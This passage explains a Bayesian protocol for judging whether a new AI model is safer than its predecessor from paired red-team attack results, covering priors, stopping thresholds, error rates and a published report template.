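The enthusiastic prior gives a Bayes factor of 9, lower than the 15 from a uniform prior on the same pairs. Someone who expected an improvement thinks that if the new model is less safe, it is probably only slightly less safe, which would make three failures in a row by the old model less surprising. The final odds are as high as 63 to 1 because of the starting odds, not because the data are stronger evidence under this prior.

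The odds do not reach 100 to 1 under either prior, so the result would not justify a release under this loss ratio even if the regulator adopted the developer's prior. The claim has not failed either, since that would require the new model to have at least three more sole failures than the old one. The testers therefore run another 20 pairs. They would do the same after the 0-and-0 result, which leaves both sets of odds unchanged.

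If every further disagreement also went against the old model, the odds would pass 100 to 1 at the fourth disagreement under the enthusiastic prior and at the fourteenth under the sceptical prior. An old model that fails 15% of the time would need about 93 pairs to fail 14 times. A regulator who can afford only 20 pairs should know before paying for the test that it could almost never accept the claim under these rules.

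The parties should also check the error rates in advance. If both models fail 15% of the time, the chance that the protocol wrongly accepts the claim at any of its ten analyses is about 1% or less, by an approximate calculation. If the old model fails 15% of the time and the new one 1%, the protocol accepts the claim by 100 pairs about half the time and by 200 pairs about 99% of the time. However, if the old model fails only 1% of the time, it would fail about twice in 200 pairs, and the developer would have practically no chance of success however good the new model was. Parties who expect failures to be that rare need stronger attacks or a different kind of evidence. Parties who want a strict limit on false acceptances could also require an e-value.

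These figures assume independent pairs, so a proper simulation should include templates that break only one of the models. It should also include scoring mistakes.

Finally, the parties agree on what to publish. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from AI companies and found only one result that gave both the exact number of failures and the exact number of trials. None described how far the trials depended on one another. Kaur's reporting template asks for both, along with the trial unit, the evidence threshold, and the loss ratio and prior odds behind it. For the first 20 pairs, the evaluator could publish this:

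> We ran 20 attacks from 20 templates once on each model. Three broke only the old model, none broke only the new model, none broke both and 17 broke neither. The odds that the new model is safer are 2.8 to 1 under the sceptical prior and 63 to 1 under the enthusiastic prior. The agreed threshold is 100 to 1 under the sceptical prior, based on a loss ratio of 100 and even prior odds. The 95% upper limit on the new model's failure rate is 13.9%. We excluded no trials, and the developer redacted nothing. We decided to run 20 more pairs.

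The report should include the upper limit because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still fail too often to release. Publishing all four counts lets a reader who rejects both priors repeat the calculation with a different prior.
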